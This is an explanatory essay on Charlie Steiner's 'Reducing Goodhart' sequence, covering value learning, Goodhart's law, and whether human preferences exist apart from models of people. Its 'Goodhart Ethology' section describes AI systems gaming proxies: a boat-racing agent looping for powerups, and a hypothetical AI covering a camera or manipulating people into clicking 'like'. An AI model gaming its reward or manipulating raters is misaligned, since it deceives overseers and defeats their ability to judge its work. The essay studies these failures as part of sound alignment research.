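# Charlie Steiner's "Reducing Goodhart" and the problem of modeling human values

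## Charlie Steiner, value learning and the case for a fixed target

Charlie Steiner is an independent writer on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. Most of his work concerns value learning, which means having an AI infer human preferences from data about people instead of writing the goal down by hand. *Reducing Goodhart*, his sequence of five posts on the Alignment Forum, argues that the preferences an AI finds depend on how it models people, so it has to learn how people want to be modeled. Others who work on value learning often picture human preferences as fixed facts that an AI will either find or miss.

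Steiner has a PhD in condensed matter physics and used to post under the name Manfred on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate takes place. CEEALAR, which houses researchers in Blackpool, England, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grant-maker, supported the sequence. In December 2022 he published a series of short numbered "takes", several of them on how companies train language models. He wrote longer posts in 2023, then published three posts in 2024 and none in 2025. In January 2026 he posted a simulation of proportional-representation voting methods, most of it the work of the coding agent Claude Code.

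### Inferring a goal from behavior

Writing goals down by hand has long had a poor reputation. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), open with King Midas, who asks for everything he touches to turn to gold and loses his food, his water and his daughter. Van Roy blames Midas's inaccurate specification of his preferences. In value learning, the AI instead infers what people value. The LessWrong entry *Value learning* credits the idea to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*, in which the AI considers many possible sets of human values, weighs each by how likely it is, and acts on the weighted combination. A similar idea underlies current practice. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, sees the satisfaction of human preferences as the concept behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model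 toward outputs that a learned predictor of human ratings scores highly.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the version with the most explicit mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behavior that earns a lot of it, while the inverse problem is to find a reward that would explain observed behavior. Because people make mistakes, the learner needs an assumption about how desires lead to actions. If it treated every action as a perfect expression of desire, it would conclude that someone who burns toast likes burnt toast. The usual assumption is that people maximize a utility function (a single numerical score over outcomes) but make random mistakes, with worse mistakes exponentially rarer. Formally, the person picks option *a* with probability proportional to exp(βQ(*a*)), where Q(*a*) is how good the option is for them and β is how reliably they choose.

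Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee nine times in ten. Then exp(β × gap) = 9, where the gap is the difference in value between tea and coffee, so β × gap is about 2.2. A learner that assumes β = 1 estimates the gap at 2.2 units, and one that assumes a more consistent chooser, with β = 2, estimates it at 1.1. Both learners treat the choices as noisy measurements of values that existed before anyone measured them.

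### How a proxy fails

If there is a score to find, one danger is finding something that is only close to it. Steiner illustrates this with a school test. Scores on a test of 100 questions correlate with how much students know, but changing schools in whatever way raises scores leads them to teach only those 100 questions. Steiner writes V, for True Values, for what people really want, and U for the measurable proxy. Goodhart's law says that optimizing U tends to break its correlation with V. The economist Charles Goodhart originally made a narrower point in 1975, about statistical regularities that collapse once someone uses them for control.

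The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treated them more formally. The simplest is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for U also selects for the difference between U and V. Let V and the noise be independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let U = V + noise. V accounts for half of U's variance, so an option's expected V is half its score. Among options that score U = 4, V and the noise therefore each average 2, even though the measurement is unbiased and the noise averages zero over all options.

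This effect is mild when every score is equally noisy. Expected V still rises with U, so the top-scoring option remains the best bet, and Garrabrant calls the regressional kind by far the most benign of the four. But if a second option has a noise variance of only 1/4, its expected V is four fifths of its score, so a 3 on that measure (expected V of 2.4) beats a 4 on the noisier one. When a commenter raised this condition, Steiner agreed and added that fitting a curve to data automatically produces uneven noise, because the candidate curves agree near the data points and diverge far from them.

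Extremal failures happen when a hard search ends at extreme cases, where the usual correlation no longer helps. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, owed his 8′11″ to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also gives a geometric example, in which U and V are positively correlated but only points inside a large circle around the origin are allowed. If you draw a few points and keep the one with the highest U, it will probably have a good V too. With enough points, though, the one with the highest U will be at the far edge of the circle in the U direction, where the boundary forces V to be about zero despite the correlation.

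The school test is mostly a causal failure. Scores tracked education because knowledge leads to right answers, but drilling the 100 questions raises scores without making students more knowledgeable. Garrabrant's example of a causal failure is someone who takes up basketball to grow taller. Adversarial failures need a second party with its own aims. For example, if a team picks players by height, hopeful players may lie about their height.

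### The case for keeping V

Each of these definitions uses V. Steiner wants to do without V because he thinks humans have no such thing. Those who want to keep it have good reasons.

One argument for a fixed target, V, is that "misaligned" seems to mean nothing without it. To call an AI misaligned is to say that it aims at the wrong thing, which appears to require a right thing. Without some V, a critic of the test-driven schools could say that education had changed, but it is hard to see how they could say that it had got worse. Steiner takes this argument seriously. In a discussion under an early version of the sequence, he said the big question was how anyone can talk formally about misalignment without assuming a unique standard to judge the results by.

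The commenter in that discussion had a subtler defense, which does not require believing in V. Goodhart's law can serve as an impossibility result, and someone proving an impossibility should grant the other side as much as they can. Here, that means granting that true values exist and the AI only has to find them. If optimizing a proxy goes wrong even then, the absence of true values would not fix the problem. Engineers similarly use an ideal heat engine, which nobody can build, to set a limit on real ones. The argument works well as a warning but is less useful to a designer, because proving that the best case fails does not rank real designs. The commenter also hedged by saying that without true values the difficulty gets worse, "or different at the very least", and Steiner's sequence is largely about that qualification.

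The way people talk also suggests that there is a fact about what they want. Someone leaves the law after ten years and says they never wanted to be a lawyer, and perhaps their friends saw it sooner. It is hard to make sense of that mistake unless there was a fact to be mistaken about. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of the sequence, Steiner describes the assumption of a unique fact about what we desire as "so convenient as to be almost inescapable", though he refuses to build a value learner on it.

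The fixed-target view is also compatible with changing tastes. Another commenter proposed indexing preferences to circumstances: a person might prefer apples in the ancestral environment and Doritos in the modern one, and also have preferences about which environment to live in. An AI would check which environment the person was in before choosing their food. This is still a problem if the preferred environment depends on the current one, but the commenter saw that as an ordinary inconsistency, like wanting an orange whenever one is holding an apple. The commenter argued that any being with varying preferences would need some method for resolving such inconsistencies. Steiner replied that people lack a coherent set of preferences even within a single environment.

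Current research still uses the idea of a fixed target. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) write G for the developer's true goal and M for the objective that training optimizes, and ask what happens to G as training pushes M higher. They draw on recent theorems in which the answer depends on the discrepancy M − G, and in particular on its tail, meaning how often it takes extreme values. If extreme values are more common in G than in the discrepancy, a very high M usually reflects a high G, and optimization stays useful. As the discrepancy's tail gets heavier relative to G's, error increasingly accounts for the highest scores. The correlation between M and G then falls to zero or turns negative, at which point further optimization does harm, in the worst case without limit. Mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of distributions. Because nobody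 can write G down, nobody can measure the tail of M − G, so developers cannot tell beforehand where optimization will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimization on principle, by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent.

In the same paper, Maier and colleagues concede that a coherent utility function "rarely exists" even for a single individual, and they cite experiments in which people systematically violate the consistency axioms it requires. This is awkward for their theorems, which measure the gap between M and G, because if there is usually no G, it is unclear what M is being compared with. The argument can survive on the impossibility reading, which grants G for the sake of the proof, but granting G doesn't make it something that an AI might find.

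### Two candidates for V

Some people think they can say what V is. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had reflected on it. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a LessWrong post that offers a rival proposal, calls CEV the long-standing answer to what "human values" means. CEV easily explains why the unhappy lawyer was wrong, since a better-informed version of the same person would have chosen differently.

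A commenter asked Steiner how V relates to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and suggested that if the two differ, we could optimize for CEV anyway, which would in effect make CEV V. Steiner answered that CEV "is not a utility function. It is mostly poetry." He added that people have values in the ordinary sense of the word, but there is no single utility function from which any deviation is bad.

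This is a weak refutation, but it points to a real difficulty. To serve as V, CEV has to evaluate every outcome an AI might bring about, so someone must decide how much more the extrapolated people know, in what order they learn it, and what happens when they disagree. Elsewhere in the sequence, Steiner gives the example of destructive uploading, in which a machine copies a person's mind into a computer and destroys the brain in the process. Similar people might disagree about whether this is good for you, and your own view might depend on the order in which you had read certain books. Maier and colleagues likewise judge CEV no easier to specify than the preferences it was meant to replace. A defender can reply that any reasonable procedure will do, even if its details are arbitrary. That does produce a V by stipulation, but the dispute is then about who should choose the procedure.

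Moral realists locate the target outside people. Steiner wrote *Value learning for moral essentialists* for readers who feel that there is some essence of goodness "out there" that humans interact with, and who wonder how an AI could learn right from wrong without interacting with it too. He answers that if humans have moral knowledge, an AI can learn it from them, just as you can learn from a trustworthy source that lithium is the third element without doing the experiment yourself.

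One obvious worry about a fixed target is that it could prevent moral progress. An AI that had learned the moral rules of the 1700s would have learned that slavery was acceptable. Steiner agrees that a list of rules goes out of date, and says that the AI should instead learn the intuitions and dispositions that lead humans to make moral judgments. If sent back to the 1700s, that AI would "maybe" become an abolitionist. The hedge matters because slaveholders also had human intuitions and dispositions, and an AI that learned from them would need some way to tell which of those to keep.

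One commenter doubted that realists needed persuading. The commenter thought a realist should welcome value learning and would expect an AI's values to converge whatever data it started from, while an anti-realist would expect the data to matter a great deal. On this view, the risk is that realists will be careless in designing the learner. Steiner conceded that he was not sure anyone matched his essentialist, a character he had modeled mostly on the philosopher Robert Nozick. Even so, the post brings out that realists and anti-realists share a problem. If an AI can learn to be good only from people, it has to interpret them, whether or not moral facts exist.

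### Why no learner can pass

Anyone who designs a value learner with V as the standard starts at a disadvantage. The AI learns some U from finite data about people, and U will differ from V. Manheim and Garrabrant say the regressional effect "cannot be avoided", because any inexact metric diverges from the goal in the tail. A better method yields a better U, but U is still a proxy, and a more capable AI searches further into the tail.

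The designer cannot check the result either. Comparing U with V requires having V, and designers have only what people do, say and approve of, which is the kind of evidence the AI learned from. In a later comment, Steiner contrasted ethics with science, saying that ethics "doesn't 'hit back'" when the AI is wrong. A bridge built on bad physics falls down, but an AI that mistakes a systematic human flaw for a human value may win people's approval by exploiting the flaw.

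None of this proves disaster. In the worked example, the option with U = 4 was still the best choice, and Maier and colleagues allow for a case in which optimization stays useful. The problem for the learner is that nobody can tell from the inside which case they are in. Maier and colleagues keep the idea of a true goal and accept that this limits optimization. Steiner had set out to write about AI designs that evade Goodhart's law, but found that this framing was leading him to talk nonsense. Every possible design fails under it because its builders could not find V, so he decided that the standard was at fault.

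## Whether human preferences exist apart from a model of the human

Steiner gave up V because he thinks people have no preferences of that kind until someone models them. He does not deny that humans want things, but he thinks that saying someone wants something means using a model that helps predict them, and that several such models can fit the same person but imply different wants.

### From thermostats to heroin

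His argument starts with a thermostat that has one temperature sensor, one set point and one output, which turns the furnace on whenever the sensed temperature is too low. You could describe it as an agent that wants the house to be at the set point, and in an ordinary house that description predicts its behavior well. But if you blocked the vents leading upstairs, an agent that wanted the whole house warm would try to unblock them, while the thermostat would carry on as if it only wanted the downstairs to be at the set point.

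A more mechanical description can cover both houses. If you keep adding environments, you end up with something like "it wants to increase its output signal when the input voltage is below the voltage set by the dial". By then the word "wants" adds nothing, and you might as well describe the thermostat in terms of physics. Steiner thinks it is a mistake to keep asking which of these things the thermostat really wanted.

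Steiner then applies this to himself. In the ancestral environment, he would act like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If Doritos were available, he would eat those instead, so the model would have to change to "wants to eat things that taste good". If he were given heroin, he would act like someone who wants more heroin, and predicting that would require anatomy and chemistry instead of tastes. Each model works in more environments than the one before, and looks less like a description of a person with desires.

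The wider model, in which people loved tasty food before Doritos existed, is not necessarily the truer one. If covering Doritos made a model truer, covering heroin as well would make it truer still, and few people would want an AI to act on that model. Steiner said in a comment that if we are trying to generalize the everyday notion of "our values", we should be really confident that a description that is simple in terms of chemistry will not be a good one. The fruit model isn't obviously right either, since it fails in any modern supermarket. We therefore can't use predictive success to decide how wide the model should be, and Steiner concludes that true values are not found at any one level of description.

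One commenter pointed out that humans, unlike the thermostat, can introspect on their desires, so a good model of those desires must also model introspection. Steiner mostly agreed, but he thinks introspection is better at producing talk than at ranking states of the universe. He added that the mind has no separate part that does the introspecting, so picking one out means choosing another model.

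### Five choices

Explaining behavior by beliefs and desires is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) summarizes Dennett's position: whether something is an agent depends on the observer, but how well a given observer can predict it by treating it as an agent is an objective fact. Martians who could work out our every move from physics might not need to think of us as agents. In a comment on jbkjr's post, Steiner added that one human can support more than one intentional-stance model, and that which model you get depends on the person, the observer, the environment and what the observer hopes to gain by modeling.

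The first version of his introduction to *Reducing Goodhart* listed the choices that any inference of preferences has to make:

- what state the environment is in
- which physical system to infer the preferences of
- how to make inferences from that system
- how to resolve inconsistencies
- how to extrapolate the preferences to new contexts

Someone might say every morning that they want to quit smoking, then buy cigarettes after a few drinks. To model this person's preferences, an AI has to decide whether the morning or the evening is the relevant environment, and whether the system it is studying includes the alcohol. It has to decide how to weigh statements against purchases when they conflict. It also has to guess what the person would want if harmless cigarettes existed. Two AIs could observe the same behavior but make these choices differently, so one might throw the cigarettes away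 and the other might order more.

This is also why Steiner rejects the proposal to treat preferences as specific to circumstances. Under this proposal, an AI would assemble a person's overall preferences from many local ones, the most local of which would come directly from facts about the person. But the smoker's preferences are already inconsistent within a single evening. Steiner argues that unless people act like rational maximizers at some level, even the most local preferences have the same problems as the whole, and there is nothing more local that could resolve them. He accepts that one could try to infer utility functions better, though someone would have to specify what "better" means. He prefers to use models of preferences that are not utility functions.

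### Two minus signs

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann gave the problem a mathematical form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior. An observer sees at most the behavior, p(R). A rational planner whose reward R favors tea will choose tea. An anti-rational planner, which always chooses the option its reward ranks lowest, will also choose tea if its reward is −R. The two behave identically in every possible situation, so an observer cannot tell them apart by collecting more data.

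The same thing happens with the standard formula for noisy choice. For the person who picks tea over coffee nine times in ten, β × gap was about 2.2. A β of 1 with a gap of 2.2 fits these choices exactly as well as a β of −1 with a gap of −2.2, which would describe someone who prefers coffee but usually picks tea by mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that picking the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that specifies the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program, so the rational and anti-rational versions are about equally simple. Worse, some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. For example, the reward could be zero for everything, and the planner could ignore it and output the observed behavior. Any explanation has to contain enough information to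 specify the behavior, and this one contains almost nothing else. An explanation that correctly sorts a person's actions into desires and mistakes also has to contain the sorting, so it will probably be longer.

Steiner gives an informal version of this in a comment on *Training human models is an unsolved problem*, his post on value learning by fitting models of people. You can always describe a human as perfectly rational by predicting their next action from the motion of their atoms and then saying they assigned that action high utility. Nothing in a description in terms of atoms counts as a mistake. Driving without a seatbelt is usually dumb because people don't want to die, but you can only say that if you already describe people as having wants.

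A commenter on *Reducing Goodhart* thought that there could still be human preferences to find. The commenter pictured a family of models of a person, each with different settings for beliefs and desires. Obviously no setting predicts a human exactly. The more interesting claim would be that no setting is even close to good enough, and the commenter thought Steiner's five choices showed only that good settings are hard to find or define. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out such preferences either, since it is compatible with a real R that behavior never reveals.

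Steiner replied that he was mostly arguing against the naive picture in which humans have a utility function and we grade the AI against it, and he accepted that he needed to make his claim clearer. I think his examples support a better reply, which is that several settings are good enough, they imply different things about what the person wants, and nothing about the person makes one of them correct. In another thread he asked on what grounds we would call a number a utility function, even if the brain did store one for every state of the universe. Defenders of hidden preferences then have to explain what would make a particular setting the right one, though this does not prove that nobody can.

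### Modeling people the way people do

In practice, nobody suspects their friends of being anti-rational. People share a rough way of inferring desires from behavior, and Steiner wants an AI to copy it. He calls this the problem of the artificial intentional stance.

One approach is to write a model of a person, with one part for beliefs and another for values, and tune it until it fits the data. *Training human models is an unsolved problem* describes a tension in this approach. If the model is *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, its values are clear but absurd. Because people buy lottery tickets and leave their seatbelts off, the model implies that these things are intrinsically valuable and worth preserving into the far future. Because people aren't taking the best action to ensure humanity's survival, it implies that survival doesn't matter much to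 them. Allowing for laziness and bias makes the model more realistic, but the more often actions can depart from values, the less you can infer about the values from the actions.

Steiner used to assume that training for predictive accuracy would automatically yield human values, given the right model of humans. He came to suspect that no such model exists, because any model expressive enough to learn human values could also predict people in ways that humans don't.

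A second approach is to let the AI model the world in any way and then add a rule that humans are special objects with desires. Steiner's example is an AI that has to learn that you want to eat a strawberry. Another person who understands this thinks of eating as something people do and of the strawberry as something people can pick, buy or eat, rather than combining a psychological model of you with a biochemical model of the fruit. The psychologist James J. Gibson called such possibilities for action affordances. To most people a door affords opening, while an experienced thief may see ways around it. The AI therefore needs to model the whole world in terms of what it affords humans, and that model must include "eat" and "strawberry" as well as "you" and "want".

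Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI treats its task as a game played jointly with a human whose goals it has to infer, has the same problem. The method assumes that an agent produces the AI's inputs, but the entire universe produces them. If the AI can model only part of the universe, nothing guarantees that this part will correspond to a human.

Training for accuracy won't fix this, because the intentional stance is supposed to differ from the AI's most accurate model of the world. Rewarding efficiency as well might help, since people may use the intentional stance because it takes little effort. But the psychological models people use have changed over history, so efficiency doesn't single out one of them. Steiner concludes that the AI needs information from humans about how they think of humans. He considers a training penalty that favors human-like models, but it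 would be so complicated that the AI might have to learn it too, and then something would have to ground that learning.

Language might offer a shortcut to modeling human values, because people's sentences already describe the world in human terms. *Training human models is an unsolved problem* notes that GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict the next word, could answer a question about the date of Magna Carta, and suggests that one might extract a model of human values in a similar way. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* gives a more pessimistic view of an AI that learns from sensory data and human text together. With enough resources, pressure to predict well would push the AI toward a lower level of abstraction, and once it encoded the world differently from us, its concepts would stop generalizing as ours do. This argument concerns what happens in the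 limit of large resources, so it gives little indication of how soon the problem would appear.

A commenter challenged the idea that an accurate model of humans could leave out wanting. If you model humans as somewhat complicated thermostats, you won't predict that one of them will write a post about humans being somewhat complicated thermostats. Knowing what people want also helps us predict those who are smarter than we are. You can be confident that Garry Kasparov will beat a random chess player, even though you can't predict his moves, because you know he is trying to win.

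Steiner replied that a simulation of every atom would reproduce the post without mentioning desires. A less extreme model might have psychological parts but divide the role of "wants" among several of them, which would sometimes conflict. It could reproduce everything people say about wanting without any single part representing a want. The commenter doubted that a person could use such a model to predict someone smarter, but granted that an AI might not need the intentional stance. Steiner needs little more than that concession, since he is worried about AIs with much more computing power than we have. Even an AI that had to use the concept of wanting would have to decide which wants to attribute to whom.

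The same commenter pointed out that anyone building an AI already wants something from it. Steiner agrees, in the ordinary sense of "want". He imagines an opponent who says that a person's model of themselves must then be the privileged one, and that the AI could look it up. He answers that he uses several models of himself, all vague and fallible.

### Beliefs and meanings as approximations

Steiner takes the same view of much else in philosophy. *Philosophy as low-energy approximation* (Steiner, 2019) compares beliefs, meanings and references to the descriptions physicists use for cold matter. Describing a soup of fundamental particles in terms of atoms is a good approximation only when the soup is cold enough. Likewise, beliefs are basic elements of an approximate model of people that works only in a limited range of situations (its domain of validity).

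He therefore distrusts extreme thought experiments. In Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a second Earth periodically exchanges people with ours, and philosophers ask what those people's beliefs are about. Steiner thinks this exercise mostly produces junk because it pushes the approximation too far, even though it feels like insight into the nature of belief. He suggests that in ethics there may be no such thing as "what we really value in all possible physical situations".

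A commenter called TAG replied that a failed thought experiment is still useful because it shows that we need a more comprehensive theory. TAG also observed that a physicist can object to a model that leaves out friction without believing in essences. That is fair, and so the breakdown of one model of human values can't show that no better one exists. But the thermostat gives Steiner a further reason for doubt, because the wanting gradually disappeared as the models of the thermostat became more comprehensive, whereas a model that adds friction still includes the sliding block.

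Steiner's reading of W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* shows that he doesn't think all interpretations of a person are equally good. Quine asked how a linguist could translate an unknown language from behavior alone. In *Two hot takes about Quine* (2023), Steiner objects that Quine pictures children learning language almost entirely through reward, as when parents encourage a baby to say "mama". People also learn a great deal without such feedback, and Steiner thinks a more accurate account would make the translation problem subtler. He also rejects Quine's view that thought operates on something like sentences. If thoughts don't correspond neatly to language, an AI can treat a person's statement that they want to quit smoking as evidence about them, but not as a readout of a stored preference.

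### Whether learners converge on the same concepts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth offers a more hopeful view. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world has a limited number of useful high-level summaries, so many different learners will converge on roughly the same concepts. If human values are among these concepts, an AI might find them without being told how.

To see why this could be true, suppose you flip a roughly fair coin of unknown bias 2,000 times. Once you know the bias, the first thousand flips don't help you predict the second thousand. You can also estimate the bias from either half alone, typically to within about 1.6 percentage points. Two learners who saw different halves would reach nearly the same estimate, because both halves depend on the same bias. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell proved that under conditions like these,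 agents with differently structured models can translate a concept from one model to the other. Human desires might work like the coin's bias. They affect what people say, buy and regret, and if one hidden cause explained all of these, good learners would tend to find it.

Convergence has some experimental support. Embedding models turn a passage of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues learned to translate one model's numbers into another's without knowing of any passage that both models had encoded. This worked across different architectures and training data, and it would be very hard unless the models arranged meanings in similar ways. But all these models learned from human writing, so their arrangements may be similar because people had already chosen the concepts.

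In one of his takes of December 2022, Steiner objected that there are too many natural abstractions. The smoker's craving, their considered wish to quit and what they would tell a doctor are all stable patterns that show up in many places. Every good learner might find all three, but would still have to choose which to call the smoker's values. In the next take, he added that learners with limited resources may settle for heuristics that take less computation instead of the concepts an ideal learner would use. In a third, he advised researchers to talk less about "the human's utility function", because the phrase implies that someone has already made the choice.

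The coin has one bias that explains everything the flips have in common. Whether human preferences have a similar common cause is partly an empirical question, and evidence that models share concepts such as "dog" or "strawberry" doesn't answer it. If human preferences did have such a cause, Steiner's case would be much weaker.

Others have moved away from utility functions without adopting Steiner's view of models. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences fail to capture the rich content of human values, and that some values can't be ranked on a single scale. They would align an AI with standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that are negotiated by the people affected. Steiner keeps preferences but gives up the idea that there is one correct way to infer them. Negotiated standards would let people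 make some of the choices, but an AI would still have to interpret what the negotiators meant.

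## How "Reducing Goodhart" restates Goodhart's law

After giving up V, Steiner still had to explain what goes wrong when people optimize a proxy. The title of his sequence is a pun on "reducing". He wants AIs to do less of what Goodhart's law describes, and also to reduce the law in the scientific sense, by explaining how it emerges from people and the models they make of one another.

The sequence began in August 2021, and Steiner later rewrote it thoroughly. The current version has five posts: *Introduction to Reducing Goodhart*, *Competent Preferences*, *Goodhart Ethology*, *Models Modeling Models* and *Goodhart: Endgame*.

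### Competent preferences

Most of what people know about Goodhart's law comes from stories. In one that Steiner uses, trainers gave dolphins a fish for each piece of trash they removed from their pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard trash and rip it up to deliver it one scrap at a time. A small model in which the trainers want a clean pool and the dolphins want fish is enough to explain what went wrong. The trainers' full utility function, if they had one, wouldn't add much to this explanation.

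Steiner calls a preference competent when you can predict a person well, across many contexts, by treating them as an agent who has it. If he competently prefers two bananas to one, he will usually choose two, no matter who offers them. But suppose his answer depended on how you asked, or on the order in which he had read the arguments for and against a second banana, and people much like him disagreed. Even if he said he preferred two, the preference would be incompetent, because it would not help you much in predicting what he would do.

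Steiner suggests scoring a model of a person by the bits of prediction it provides over some timescale, minus the bits needed to describe it. (One bit is the information in a fair coin flip.) Suppose you watch someone choose 100 times between one banana and two, and a preference for two takes 20 bits to add to your model. If they take two 95% of the time, the preference saves about 0.71 bits per choice compared with guessing at random, so it scores roughly 71 − 20 = 51. If they take two only 60% of the time, it saves about 3 bits in total and scores about −17, so the model scores higher without it.

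A commenter asked what it would mean to violate a competent preference. Steiner answered that the preference goes unsatisfied, as when someone who competently prefers two bananas gets only one. He then raised a possible worry that an even better model might describe the person as preferring two bananas except when an AI gives them one, a preference no AI could violate. He replied that competence has nothing to do with how often people get what they want. Someone who has only ever received one banana at a time may still competently want two, if wanting two helps explain how they have reacted to getting one.

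These preferences don't have to explain everything about a person. Steiner compares them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law works well over a limited range of conditions, and physicists use it without assuming it is fundamental.

An AI can't avoid violating some competent preferences, because they conflict. Steiner wants to eat bacon and to stay slim, and both desires help to predict him. In the dolphin story, though, almost nothing conflicts with the trainers' preference against a pool full of tiny scraps of trash. You would predict them much worse if you supposed that they wanted the scraps. Steiner calls this sort of preference one-sided, and the easy examples of Goodhart's law are the ones that violate a one-sided preference.

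A preference's competence is a poor measure of its importance because it depends on what is useful to the predictor. A trivial preference about bananas can score higher on competence than a value that someone cares about deeply but still understands only vaguely. Steiner doubts, however, that a preference can matter very much if it is useless for predicting the person.

A bigger gap is that the score can only be used to find preferences in agent-shaped models, and Steiner doesn't define "agent-shaped". Without that restriction, the best-scoring model of a person might not include desires at all. He calls the missing definition "magic", his word for something that should be possible but nobody knows how to do. The definition would also have to allow for human limitations. For example, people aren't taking the physically possible actions that would cure cancer, but that doesn't mean they want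 cancer to exist.

### When people mispredict an AI

*Goodhart Ethology*, named after the study of animal behavior in the wild, looks at situations where Goodhart's law naturally arises. Steiner had planned to describe each failure without mentioning True Values, but he found this hard. In many of the cases, people were wrong about what the AI would do, and it is difficult to describe such an obvious failure without sounding as if you are talking about objective values.

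OpenAI trained an AI to get a high score in Coast Runners, a boat-racing game. The boat drove in a circle collecting the same three powerups, crashing and on fire, and never finished the race. Steiner argues that a model in which the programmers wanted to win but made a mistake predicts them better overall than one in which they wanted the boat to hit walls. This only works if a preference can have exceptions. If it had to match a person's behavior in every context, the boat would be evidence that the programmers never wanted to win.

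Optimizing for a proxy sometimes works. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, training an AI for a high score produced superhuman play that people were happy with. The score was still an imperfect proxy, since bricks at the back are worth more and the AI favors them even if people would rather finish the round sooner. But the game is so small that it contains no disastrous way of scoring well. An AI acting in the real world has far more options, so Steiner doesn't think this success will carry over.

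If people can't write down a reward, they can label examples of good and bad outcomes and train a classifier on the labels. This goes wrong when an AI searches for whatever the classifier rates highest. Steiner compares the result to images altered to make a dog classifier as confident as possible. Those images are grotesque, and no human labeler would approve them. A future that an AI chose this way would probably violate so many one-sided preferences that people could see it was bad without settling the vague ones.

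A more dangerous AI would learn to predict the labeling process itself. It might cover a camera with a nice picture, or do whatever got people to click "like", whether or not they liked it. Steiner asks how this differs from value learning, which also looks for patterns in what people approve of and then acts on them. He answers that a value learner should explain the clicks as the actions of a fallible person with beliefs and desires. This explanation may be worse at predicting clicks, but it allows for the possibility that people click "like" on something they would hate if they understood it.

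One way to avoid these failures is to search less hard. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary plans, keeps those that score best on its proxy, and picks one of them at random. Because it doesn't look for the highest-scoring plan, it is unlikely to find a bizarre one. But if it keeps the top 1%, its typical choice ranks only around the top one in 200, and Steiner thinks this is too weak for problems that people find hard. The method also becomes less mild with repetition. Each choice can make an action up to 100 times more likely than usual, so ten choices in a row can make a sequence of actions up to 10²⁰ times more likely.

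Another is to imitate people. Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model from 2021, predicted what a programmer would type, and people used its predictions as solutions. Steiner says that it had in a sense learned human values for code, but jumbled together with human biases and habits. An imitator is also limited by the people it learned from. Its predictions become less reliable when you use it to predict the work of someone far cleverer, because that takes it outside its training data.

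### When people object to how an AI models them

Suppose designers patch a system until it stops producing grotesque results and manipulating its raters. They ask it to plan an event, and it proposes something so strange that people can't competently judge whether they would like it. People have no one-sided preference against the plan, but Steiner wouldn't trust it because he wouldn't trust the process that produced it. He would feel differently if the plan came from an AI that interpreted people as they want to be interpreted, even if he still couldn't judge it. Similarly, you can want to win at chess without being able to evaluate a grandmaster's plan for winning.

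Steiner explains what makes an AI trustworthy in terms of people's meta-preferences, by which he means their preferences about how others infer, model and reconcile their preferences. He offers this as an alternative to the natural view that only a trustworthy AI knows our True Values. The system that planned the event may have ignored people's meta-preferences.

Inverse reinforcement learning makes this harder to avoid, because someone has to choose a model of the human before the learning starts. The usual model treats human mistakes as random, which doesn't match how people think about their own mistakes, and Steiner sees no single correct model to replace it with. Feedback can catch some bad choices of model. If a robot fetching coffee is about to run over a baby and sees people lunge for the stop button, it might conclude that it has misjudged what they want. But an AI with a bad enough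 model may take people's reactions as confirmation that it was right. An AI with a good model would also find its expectations confirmed, so an AI can't use that confirmation to tell whether its model is good.

### Relative Goodhart

Steiner restates Goodhart's law by replacing "proxy" with "one model" and "True Values" with "other models", especially those that people find obvious when they reason in words. In his version, if an AI makes the world extremely good according to one reasonable model of what people want, the result is often bad according to others. He calls this Relative Goodhart, and the usual version Absolute Goodhart. In the dolphin story, the two versions lead to the same conclusion, because the trainers want a clean pool according to every reasonable model of them.

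Manheim and Garrabrant defined their mechanisms by comparing a metric with a goal, but the same arguments work for comparing two models. In the regressional case, suppose models A and B are each the sum of a shared component and an independent component of their own, and every component has mean 0 and variance 1. Among options that A scores at 4, the shared component averages 2, and so does B's score. An AI that searches for high scores on A will therefore tend to find options that score lower on B than on A. The shared component depends on which models you are comparing, so it isn't the same thing as V.

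In the extremal case, two models agree in ordinary situations but differ in extreme ones. Steiner has an example from another discussion. Today, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants their organs to stay in their present condition would mostly make the same choices. With better technology, the first might be happy to become a cyborg, while the second would refuse. If both descriptions fit you equally well now, an AI that optimized one of them could do something you would hate according to the other.

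Models also differ in how finely they divide up a person's life. When Steiner says he likes dancing, he means an activity that takes up part of his day, like taking the bus, whereas his liking for the taste of sugar is about momentary sensations. He is sure he shouldn't give up dancing to stay home and eat sugar continually. A more detailed model might cover both preferences, but he doesn't want an AI to model him in as much detail as possible, so the right level of detail also depends on his meta-preferences.

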